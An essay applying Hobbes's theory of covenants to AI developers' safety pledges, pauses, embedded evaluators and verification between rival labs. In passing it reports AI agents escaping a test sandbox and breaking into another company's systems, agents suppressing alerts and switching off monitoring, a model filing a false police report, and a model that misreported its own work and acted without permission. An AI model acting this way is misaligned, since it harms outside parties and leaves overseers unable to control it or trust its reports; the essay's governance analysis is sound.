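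A Hobbesian could object that a company is more like one of Hobbes's kingdoms than like a household. But a defeated kingdom can lose its territory and its people's lives, because nothing restrains the victor. When a company loses its lead to a competitor, its staff are still protected from violence.

The danger from AI itself does not seem to supply the missing threat to life. If a rival's unsafe system could kill great numbers of people, a developer's own staff might be among them whether or not their company pauses. The grain household is safe from its neighbour's default as long as it keeps its grain, but a developer that keeps racing is still exposed to its rival's system and adds the risk from its own. Refusing to go first mainly protects its commercial position and whatever that position allows it to do.

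Developers answer that the position matters because of what they can do with it. Anthropic argues that a laboratory that falls behind can no longer do the research on leading models that might make them safer, and that it loses its ability to advance the public benefit. This could be correct, particularly if the companies that overtook it cared less about safety. A pause that left the most dangerous work to the least careful developer would be unlikely to protect anyone.

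However, this reply departs from Hobbes's argument. He excuses the first performer because nobody can give up the right of self-defence, but a company can give up its influence over an industry, and the people it hopes to benefit are mostly outsiders. The reply therefore has to rest on a forecast that the world will be safer if this company stays near the front. Every developer can make the same forecast about itself, just as each farmer in the state of nature can think that he attacks only because his neighbours might. If all developers act on that forecast, none of them will hold back.

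Anthropic has put some checks on its own use of the argument. Under version 3.4, if it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high risk industry-wide and justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other developers' systems, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. The people making these judgments still belong to the company whose lead is at stake. But the duty to report on its efforts to encourage regulation has a counterpart in Hobbes's first law, which requires a party that keeps its liberty because others keep theirs to keep seeking peace wherever it has hope of obtaining it.

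## The case that some pledges bind because one side has already performed

A developer that owes its rivals nothing may still be bound to others by its pledge. If someone gave it something of value because it had promised to pause, or to let outsiders inspect it, that person has already performed, and the developer is the second performer, like the household that has taken in the grain. It could not then excuse itself by saying that it distrusts its competitors.

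One side's performance can make a pledge binding even if nobody signed anything, since Hobbes accepts tacit contracts. But the side that claims to have performed must have given something in exchange for the pledge, not just at about the same time.

### Whether a rival has already performed

The rivals most likely to make this claim are those that adopted safeguards under the joint commitments made in Seoul in 2024. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic welcomed the promises of more than 16 companies to follow safety plans and noted that its own policy, from September 2023, was the first.

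Anthropic published its policy eight months before the companies signed at Seoul, so it cannot have been carrying out an agreement with them, and publishing first does not make it a first performer. To claim that the others owed it something, Anthropic would have to show that they signed to repay it for its example. It seems more likely that they signed because governments asked them to.

A company that acted after Seoul has a better claim. Suppose it delayed a product for two months of testing, while another signatory tested nothing and took its customers. The second company gained from the first one's restraint. But neither had made its promise to the other, so the first company could fairly say that its competitor had broken its word, though not that it had broken a promise to the first company.

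### Staff who joined because of a pledge

Employees have a stronger claim than rivals, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of "some responsible or positive practice". He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. So Anthropic knows that people rely on its conduct when they choose where to work, and it uses their reliance to pressure competitors.

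This is close to Hobbes's example of the race, whose winner can claim the prize because the giver let him run. But Hobbes thinks the winner deserves less than a party to a contract, who deserves that the other party should part with his right. The winner deserves only that the right, once the giver has parted with it, should be his "rather than another's". A runner can therefore hold the giver to the announced terms but can't ask for better ones.

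Suppose that early in 2024 a researcher took a job at Anthropic over one paying $50,000 a year more, because Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not make its systems safe. By February 2026, when Anthropic made that commitment conditional on its competitors, she had worked there for two years and given up $100,000. She can say that the company let her keep relying on its commitment. Anthropic cannot answer her by pointing to what its competitors were doing, since she promised nothing on their behalf.

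Anthropic could reply that it paid her for her work and that she knew it might revise the policy. The second point is more serious, because Hobbes says that whatever is done to a man "conformable to his own will signified to the doer" does him no injury. If she took the job on the understanding that Anthropic could rewrite its policy, she agreed in advance to the rewriting. But how far she agreed depends on what recruiters told her, and a right to revise the policy's details does not obviously include removing the part that persuaded her to take the job.

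There is also some doubt about how many people chose Anthropic for this reason. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to show they fit the company's culture have a motive to praise its practices. That weakens Amodei's evidence about recruits in general, but not the claim of a researcher who really had the other offer.

If her claim succeeds, Anthropic's board could not end the pledge by a vote, because Hobbes says that covenants end by being performed or forgiven. The company would need a release from every employee who had relied on the promise, and one refusal would bind it, because it cannot pause for some employees and carry on for the rest. It is hard to believe that Anthropic gave each recruit so much power. More plausibly, it owes them honest notice of the change, early enough for those who object to leave.

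OpenAI made its safety researchers a promise that was easier to measure when it pledged at least 20 per cent of its computing power to safety work. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said that the company had not kept the pledge, and Altman then reaffirmed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Someone who joined OpenAI to do work that required that 20 per cent, and who did her part without getting it, would be in nearly the same position as the household waiting for its timber.

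### Customers, investors and legislators

A customer who pays for a model each month and uses it that month has completed an exchange with the supplier. If she chose the supplier for its safety record, she may feel cheated when it changes its safety policy, but neither side owes the other anything for past months. She would have a claim only if the contract of sale covered the policy.

Anthropic's new shareholders gave far more. The company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, and trading began on 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But the buyers got shares for their money. They also bought them nine months after Anthropic had made its promise to pause conditional, so they can hardly say they paid for the earlier version.

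On 30 November, when Amodei announced a delay in training, the shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45. A share price may move for many reasons on a single day, but the rise is slight evidence against the argument that a developer which holds back alone must lose its investors. The case for release clauses depends largely on that argument.

Legislators might say that they have already performed their side by holding back from regulation, and Hobbes does allow forbearance to count as a sign of contract. But a legislature that waits this year can pass a law next year, so it has not given up any right. It would also have to show that it waited because of the pledges. That is hard to show in Anthropic's case, because Amodei has repeatedly asked for legislation. The argument would be much stronger against a company that helped defeat a bill by pointing to its voluntary policy and later dropped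 the policy.

### The charge that Anthropic broke its promise

Critics of the 2026 policy change have mostly attacked Anthropic's motives. Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted* refers to a "withdrawn safety brake", apparently meaning the old commitment to pause. It groups this with Anthropic's filing to sell shares and with a warning about AI that appeared days after the company raised money. It complains that Amodei's fears are always about other companies' products and never about the one Anthropic sells. thezvi is milder, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

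For Hobbes, whether someone has committed an injustice does not depend on motive. If nobody had acquired a right to Anthropic's pause, the company did no injustice by dropping it, even out of greed. If somebody had, the company wronged that person, even if it sincerely thought the world would be safer. Without an injured party, critics can accuse Anthropic only of what Hobbes calls levity, the fault of the man who is always about to give. They could accuse it of injustice to the researcher who turned down the better-paid job, so they would do better to look for people like her than to speculate about Amodei's reasons.

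### Amodei's commitment and Altman's reply

An exchange between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 comes closer than any of these cases to a covenant between rivals. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to make other developers match it. His two further steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, depended on others.

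Altman answered the same day. He called the commitment to evaluators "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. He also agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he took up only the first step of the plan. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing.

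Anthropic began to perform within about five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them in public.

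METR's 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is not part of this performance. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that work on it began well before September and was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to show whether models deceive or manipulate people. METR's first task covers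 a single large training run.

These are serious investigations, and the assessors may see unreleased models and training data. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four teams has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first purpose Amodei gave for embedding evaluators. The teams also can't read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report.

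Hobbes holds that someone who transfers a right also transfers the means of enjoying it, so a man who sells a mill cannot "turn away the stream that drives it". If Altman gave anyone a right to employee-like access, he also gave them the ordinary means by which employees learn what is going on, such as talking to colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The lack of standards is a weaker defence because Altman promised to do "the same" as another company, and anyone can now compare the two companies' arrangements.

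How much OpenAI owes depends on whether the two promises were made in exchange for each other.

| Date in 2026 | Event | If the promises were an exchange | If they were separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September, before the reply | Amodei commits Anthropic | Offer | Bare promise |
| 12 September, after the reply | Altman says OpenAI will do the same | Covenant of mutual trust | Two bare promises |
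| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | Covenant that one side has begun to perform; OpenAI owes equal access | Anthropic keeps its word; OpenAI owes nothing |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces narrower pilots | OpenAI has performed in part and owes the rest | OpenAI gives some of what it promised, without owing it |

The pledges can be read as an exchange because each company gains from the other's evaluators. Neither can safely slow down without knowing whether the other is doing so, and OpenAI can learn things from the reports of a team inside Anthropic that it could not learn from Anthropic's own assurances. Altman also replied at once and borrowed Amodei's terms. On this view, Anthropic went first in October and OpenAI has been obliged to reciprocate ever since, but only month by month, because the promise was of continuing access and Anthropic could still withdraw the access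 it gives.

The other classification seems right. Hobbes's argument assumes that the first performer would not have acted without the other's promise, but Anthropic would have. Amodei committed the company before Altman said anything, and in November he still called the step voluntary and unilateral. In October Anthropic cited its own September commitment and the White House accord as the background to METR's access, without mentioning Altman. Nothing suggests that it let METR in because OpenAI had promised to follow.

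OpenAI has also tied its pilots to the accord, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't specify employee-like access, so the pilots may well satisfy it. thezvi suspects OpenAI left out Altman's pledge because the company was retreating from it.

Other people may have acted on Altman's words even if Anthropic did not. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He thought Altman had already settled the matter in public. An evaluator that hired staff or turned down other work in September because it expected employee-like access would be like a runner in Hobbes's race. But the four organizations then signed agreements on narrower terms,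 and so probably gave up any claim to the wider ones. Apollo did keep the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

### The OpenAI Charter and bare promises

The objection to all these claims is that most pledges are bare promises. In its 2018 Charter, for example, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it would settle the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

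The promise to assist appears to stand. In September 2026, Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found the Charter's words still in place, although its focus was the definition of AGI, not this promise. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just welcomed the "AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. If he is right about OpenAI's own systems, no rival can now reach AGI first, and the promise has expired without OpenAI ever having to act on it.

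OpenAI's promise has almost every feature of a bare promise. OpenAI named no beneficiary, asked for nothing in return, and left the terms to later agreements. It also did not say that anyone else would judge which projects shared its values. A rival would therefore have a weak case for treating the promise as a prize for the safest developer to come close, because OpenAI would decide whether the winner had the right character, whereas spectators can see who wins a footrace. There is also no sign that any company began competing, or developed AI more safely, in the hope of OpenAI's help.

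Under the earlier terms of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, OpenAI's duty to share revenue would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI. Both companies had to agree to remove that provision in April 2026, because each had given something for the deal. By contrast, OpenAI could drop its promise to assist a rival without any rival's agreement.

People who helped to build OpenAI may have a better claim than its rivals. Musk, who helped to fund it in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman had broken a founding contract by putting commercial interests above the public good. OpenAI denied this, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. A donor who gives money on agreed terms has performed first. But Musk would have to show that the terms were agreed, because a gift made in the hope of a good outcome creates no obligation.

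Amodei's second essay contains a newer promise of the same kind. He thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise sounds firmer than Anthropic's formal policy because it does not depend on what rivals do. But it applies only if Anthropic itself stops believing that AI can be built safely, and nobody gave anything in return for it.

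### The training pauses as free gifts

A developer that pauses has done more than promise. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in summer 2026. OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents with its own systems, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

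*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

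Neither company asked its rivals for anything in return. If the pauses benefited those rivals, they were free gifts, and a rival that kept training through them broke no covenant. Neither Anthropic in November nor OpenAI in August could have demanded a matching pause. As far as Amodei's stated reasons show, Anthropic was also not repaying OpenAI for OpenAI's earlier pauses.

These pauses may not even count as gifts. Each company was repairing or protecting its own systems and kept the liberty to start again when it chose, so it transferred no right to anyone. Its rivals gained time only as a side effect.

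But if a pause was partly meant to benefit others, Hobbes's fourth law of nature applies, which says that someone who receives a free benefit must try to ensure the giver has "no reasonable cause to repent him of his good will". This does not require a rival to pause as well, but it would count against a rival that used the six weeks to win over Anthropic's customers with a less carefully tested model, since Anthropic would then have good reason to regret its restraint. A rival could show gratitude without giving up much, for instance by sharing what it had learned about securing its own models.

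Hobbes's reason for the law is that if people see their gifts come to nothing, "there will be no beginning of benevolence or trust". Rivals without a covenant can begin to trust one another only if one of them does something it is not obliged to do and the others do not make it regret doing so.

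## What would count as reasonable suspicion between rival developers

Suppose that two developers make a covenant of mutual trust, in which each promises the other to release no new system until the system has passed certain tests, and to publish the results. The pledges described so far fall short of this, but some have clauses that let a developer out of its pledge. Both arrangements require a standard for what a developer must learn about a rival before it may stop keeping its promise.

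### Rivalry by itself

On the always-void reading, a developer doesn't need to learn anything about its rival for its suspicion to be reasonable. Two companies that compete for the same customers, with no authority over them, already have as much reason for suspicion as Hobbes requires. Either could sign a pledge to test its systems and release an untested one the next day without wronging the other. Evidence about the other's conduct would matter only for judging whether it was wise to trust that company.

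Whether competition makes distrust reasonable depends partly on how much the companies fear a disaster that would hurt them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to improve their technology while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and if it is high, only restraint is. So in this model, rivalry alone justifies suspicion between firms that think disaster unlikely, but not between firms sufficiently afraid of it. This result assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their latest work for a while, a race becomes a possible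 outcome at every level of risk.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Many players chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90 per cent, and the planned comparison between 60 and 90 per cent showed no difference. In an exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

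These players were rivals in every round, so rivalry alone cannot explain why they switched when they did. That fits the new-cause reading slightly better. But the players had made no promises to one another, and these findings are exploratory and need to be replicated.

### Weakened policies and missing reports

On the new-cause reading, a developer must point to something that has happened since the agreement and shows that the other party does not intend to perform. The most direct sign is an announcement by that party. When Anthropic attached conditions to its commitment to pause in February 2026, it told its rivals that it would no longer pause alone in some of the cases the old policy covered. A developer that had covenanted with Anthropic on the old terms could have treated this as a new cause of fear. Anthropic might answer a charge of breach by citing its right to revise its policy,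 but the rival would still have learned what Anthropic meant to do.

A revised pledge gives rivals grounds for suspicion only about the parts that changed. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and when a company openly drops one promise, there is some reason to believe it intends to keep the others.

Unannounced departures are harder to judge. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the same complaint, reports that in May OpenAI adopted a Frontier Governance Framework under which it would rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks,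 weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project says the ratings are missing for all three major releases that followed (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra).

OpenAI disputes this reading of its duties. It evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the category that OpenAI's recent incidents had made most important.

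The complaint, if accurate, shows that ratings were missing, not that tests were skipped. Omitting one rating could be an oversight, but omitting three in a row looks deliberate. The developer may have decided to treat the new document as a summary for regulators, which would be a poor way to keep a promise but wouldn't show that it intended to release unsafe systems. The omission would break a promise to a rival to publish those ratings, but it would be weak grounds for suspicion if the developer had promised only to test.

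A missed deadline usually shows less. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Few firms have experience auditing such systems, so a company might reasonably be a month late in hiring one. A company that had not begun looking for an auditor would give more cause for concern. Missing the January date would show less than missing the December one, because the companies promised only to aim for it.

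### Unable, careless or unwilling

Hobbes calls a failure to perform a violation of faith only "if it be voluntary". A developer that fails must at least have tried to keep its pledge, just as the household whose timber burned had to make an honest effort to pay its value. Some failures are therefore not a sign of bad will, even if they do as much harm as deliberate ones.

Developers can claim inability too broadly. A company may be unable to secure its models against the most capable thieves or to show that a system is safe, but it can almost always leave the system unreleased. Inability can excuse a late report or an unfinished safeguard, but a company that promised to wait until the safeguard was ready can keep that promise by waiting.

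The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a test case for distinguishing accident from carelessness. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment that should have been isolated and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents' behaviour does not show that OpenAI wanted to harm anyone. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, and his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

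If Bonta is right, OpenAI was careless, and carelessness falls between being unable to keep a promise and being unwilling to. Hobbes asks for "unfeigned" effort, and a company that keeps using a test environment it knows leaks is making little such effort. But he also says that a righteous man is still righteous after a few unjust acts caused by sudden passion or mistakes. One escape looks like a mistake, while a second by the same route, after the company had time to close it, suggests that the company does not think keeping the promise is worth the effort.

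Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which notes that no court has tested the allegations. The number of incidents that happened after OpenAI had learned the cause and could have fixed it matters more than the total. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published its own technical report and an independent one.

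OpenAI also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. There is some support for this. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, is directed at five developers and alleges that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report. If accidents released developers from their covenants, Anthropic and OpenAI could each cite the other's accidents, and no agreement between them would last long. Nor can an accident help show whether a rival is sincere if it happens as often to sincere developers as to insincere ones.

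### Concealment

Hiding an accident is stronger grounds for suspicion than having one. A developer that means to keep its promise benefits from telling its partner what went wrong, since the partner will otherwise imagine something worse. Concealment helps a developer that means to break its promise by delaying any response.

In its complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund also says that an AI agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and cites September press reports that attribute the access to OpenAI. The access belongs with the accidents. How promptly OpenAI told the Australian government should be judged separately, because its staff, rather than its agents, controlled that. Taking a few days to find out what had happened would be innocent. But if a developer had established the facts and then waited weeks to tell the victim, its partners could reasonably ask whether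 it was also withholding information from them.

In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. But lawyers usually insist that a company facing a lawsuit say little, even if it has behaved well. A company's silence toward a prosecutor is therefore weaker evidence of misconduct than silence toward a partner it had promised reports.

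Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company intent on hiding such problems would not have published that. If rivals treated every such admission as a new reason for fear, the most candid developer would be the first to lose its partners, and the others would learn to publish less. A sensible covenant would treat reporting an incident as a sign of good will and failing to report one as a sign of bad will.

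### A release that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was more often dishonest about what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission.

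OpenAI tested a model, disliked the result and held it back, even though a rival had a very strong product. It also publicly explained why. A partner in the imagined covenant would hope to see this kind of conduct.

How much the decision shows depends on what OpenAI gave up. Altman described it as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company that cared only about sales might also withhold an assistant that lies about its work. The loss was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Holding back a system that customers wanted, and that endangered only people other than those customers, would be stronger evidence.

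### Faults known before the pledge

Hobbes does not let a developer leave an agreement over faults it knew its rival had when it signed, for the same reason that he does not let a man drop a covenant with someone he knew to be a promise-breaker. A company that made an agreement with OpenAI today would know about the Hugging Face incident and the missing ratings. It could refuse to sign or demand stricter terms because of them, but if it signed, it could not cite them as its reason for leaving.

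It is less clear whether an old fault can void a covenant if a party discovers it only after signing. The rule that the cause of fear must be new seems to exclude this. But Hobbes's reason for the rule is that a promiser accepts the risks he knows of, and that reason doesn't apply to risks the other side hid.

A party should still be responsible for knowing what it could easily have found out. Suppose Altman's reply to Amodei on 12 September had created a covenant. By then OpenAI had released all three models without the ratings, and its reports on them were public, so Anthropic could not have treated the press coverage two days later as a discovery. An unreported escape of OpenAI's agents in August would be different, because Anthropic could not have learned of it by reading.

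### How much evidence it takes

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, as in the earlier example, and a developer is 85 per cent confident in its partner when they sign, which is odds of about 5.7 to 1. All the figures here are illustrative. As with the news about the neighbour's timber, when a new sign appears, the developer divides these odds by how many times likelier the sign is to come from a partner that means to default than from one that means to keep its pledge.

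If a sign is three times as likely to come from a defector as from a developer that keeps its pledge, the odds fall to about 1.9 to 1 and confidence falls to 0.65, well below the threshold, so the covenant is void. If the sign is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a defector, the odds fall to about 4.7 to 1 and confidence is still about 0.83, so the developer must perform.

| Illustrative sign | Times likelier from a defector | Confidence afterwards | Covenant |
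|---|---|---|---|
| An accident, promptly reported | 1 | 0.85 | Binds |
| One late report | 1.2 | 0.83 | Binds |
| Two late reports with unrelated causes | 1.44 | Just under 0.80 | Void |
| A release without the promised tests, kept secret | 3 | 0.65 | Void |
| The same release, then a costly decision to hold a model back | 1.5 | 0.79 | Void |

Small signs can add up, as the third row shows, but only if they are independent. If one overworked team produced both late reports, the developer learns little more from the second, and its confidence stays near 0.83.

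The last row assumes that a defector is half as likely as a sincere developer to hold the model back. Good conduct then restores most of the lost confidence, but not all. Even if confidence rose above 0.8 again, Hobbes does not say that a void covenant becomes valid again. His sixth law of nature says that people should pardon those who repent, given "caution of the future time", which means security for their future behaviour. The two developers would need a new agreement, probably with more inspection than the old one.

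### When the danger grows but trust does not fall

A leap in capability affects a different part of the calculation. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei was calling for a slower pace. The contrast is awkward for Anthropic, but it doesn't show a will to break a promise, because Amodei had asked the industry to slow down together and Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone.

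A technical advance may increase the loss from misplaced trust. If a partner that cheats can now pull further ahead, the loss in the earlier formula might rise from 4 to 6 while the gain stays at 1. The confidence needed to go first then rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. A developer with 85 per cent confidence in its partner would be imprudent to go first, even though the partner has done nothing wrong. But Hobbes's test requires a sign that the other party does not intend to perform, and greater danger is not such a sign. The developer therefore remains bound unless it made its promise conditional on the state of the technology.

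When one company leaps ahead, there may also be more reason to suspect the company left behind than the one now in front. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, although the evidence for this was weaker than for the effect of the opponent's last move.

The parties can predict some of the growth in the danger when they sign. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. During the pause both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it waited two years, even though the visible gap would not have changed. In Gan's illustrative figures, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the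 agreement is worth to either side.

On the new-cause reading, neither country is free to leave the agreement in month 20. Both knew when they signed that chips would accumulate, so the accumulation doesn't count as a new cause. They would still be bound by an agreement that neither would sign now, which is a good reason to include a review date or an end date from the start.

### Who decides

The developer supplies every number in the calculation above. The covenant becomes void once a sign is more than about 1.4 times as likely to come from a defector as from a developer keeping its pledge. A company that wants to escape therefore need only estimate 1.5 where an impartial observer would estimate 1.2, and it might do so without noticing.

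Russia's conduct under New START, a treaty with the United States limiting nuclear weapons, shows the problem. Russia suspended its part in the treaty and alleged American non-compliance, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. No court had authority over both countries, so Russia judged its own complaint, and other governments could not overrule it even if they disbelieved it.

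Hobbes accepts that this is the situation in the state of nature, but he thinks reason recommends submitting disputes to an arbitrator. At the end of chapter 15, he separates questions of fact (was the thing done?) from questions of right (was it against the law?). Unless the parties agree to accept someone else's answer to both, he says, they are "as far from peace as ever". He also says that nobody is fit to arbitrate his own case, however fair he may be.

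Requiring the developer to state its evidence publicly is a smaller step. The developer would still decide, but it would have to name the sign, give its date and explain why it suggests unwillingness. "Competition has become more intense" would clearly not be enough, because it identifies nothing the rival has done. The rival could respond, and outsiders could notice if the developer's own conduct was no better. OpenAI has already promised to announce any use of its release clause, so this requirement would add only a little.

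Publishing evidence of a suspected breach can do harm. The best evidence may come from an employee whose job would be at risk, or from a security flaw that should not be made public. A public accusation also signals to every other party that the agreement is failing, and they may leave before anyone has checked the accusation. These are reasons to let a developer show some evidence to a third party in confidence, and the third party could reasonably give an opinion on it too.

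Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have begun to discuss a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who compared it to the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. thezvi reports that the three companies hope to form it by early 2027.

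Hobbes says that nobody should accept an arbitrator who stands to gain more from one side's victory than from the other's, because that arbitrator has taken "an unavoidable bribe". A body that three leading developers set up might judge fairly between two of them, but it would be a poor judge of a complaint by any of them against a smaller competitor, since all three would gain if the competitor lost. An auditor that one company hires and pays has a simpler version of the same conflict.

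Agreeing to accept a judge is also a covenant, and either side may fear that the other will ignore a ruling it dislikes. But the first steps carry little risk. If a developer lets inspectors in for a month and then finds that its rival has not, it has lost much less than if it had stopped training for a month.

### What outside verification can show

Most research on verification concerns agreements between governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, starts from the difficulty a state would face in performing first. It finds that researchers have proposed many verification methods but have said little about how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible. They think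 greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for these tools, and that governments could apply the same methods to companies.

Inspectors can detect large computing projects more easily than small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in two well-known models with less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and the larger experiments needed to test them are easier to detect. A pledge to delay a major training run is therefore much easier to check than a pledge to stop looking for better methods.

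Even accurate checks may come late. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms that keep to the agreed pace as long as everything they see of the rival is consistent with it, and race otherwise. This is close to the new-cause reading. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreed pace is half of full speed and that each firm sees the other's work six months late. A firm that cheats can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator would shorten the delay and so make restraint possible in more cases. However, their model assumes that what a firm sees is late but never ambiguous, and no real inspector could guarantee such clear evidence.

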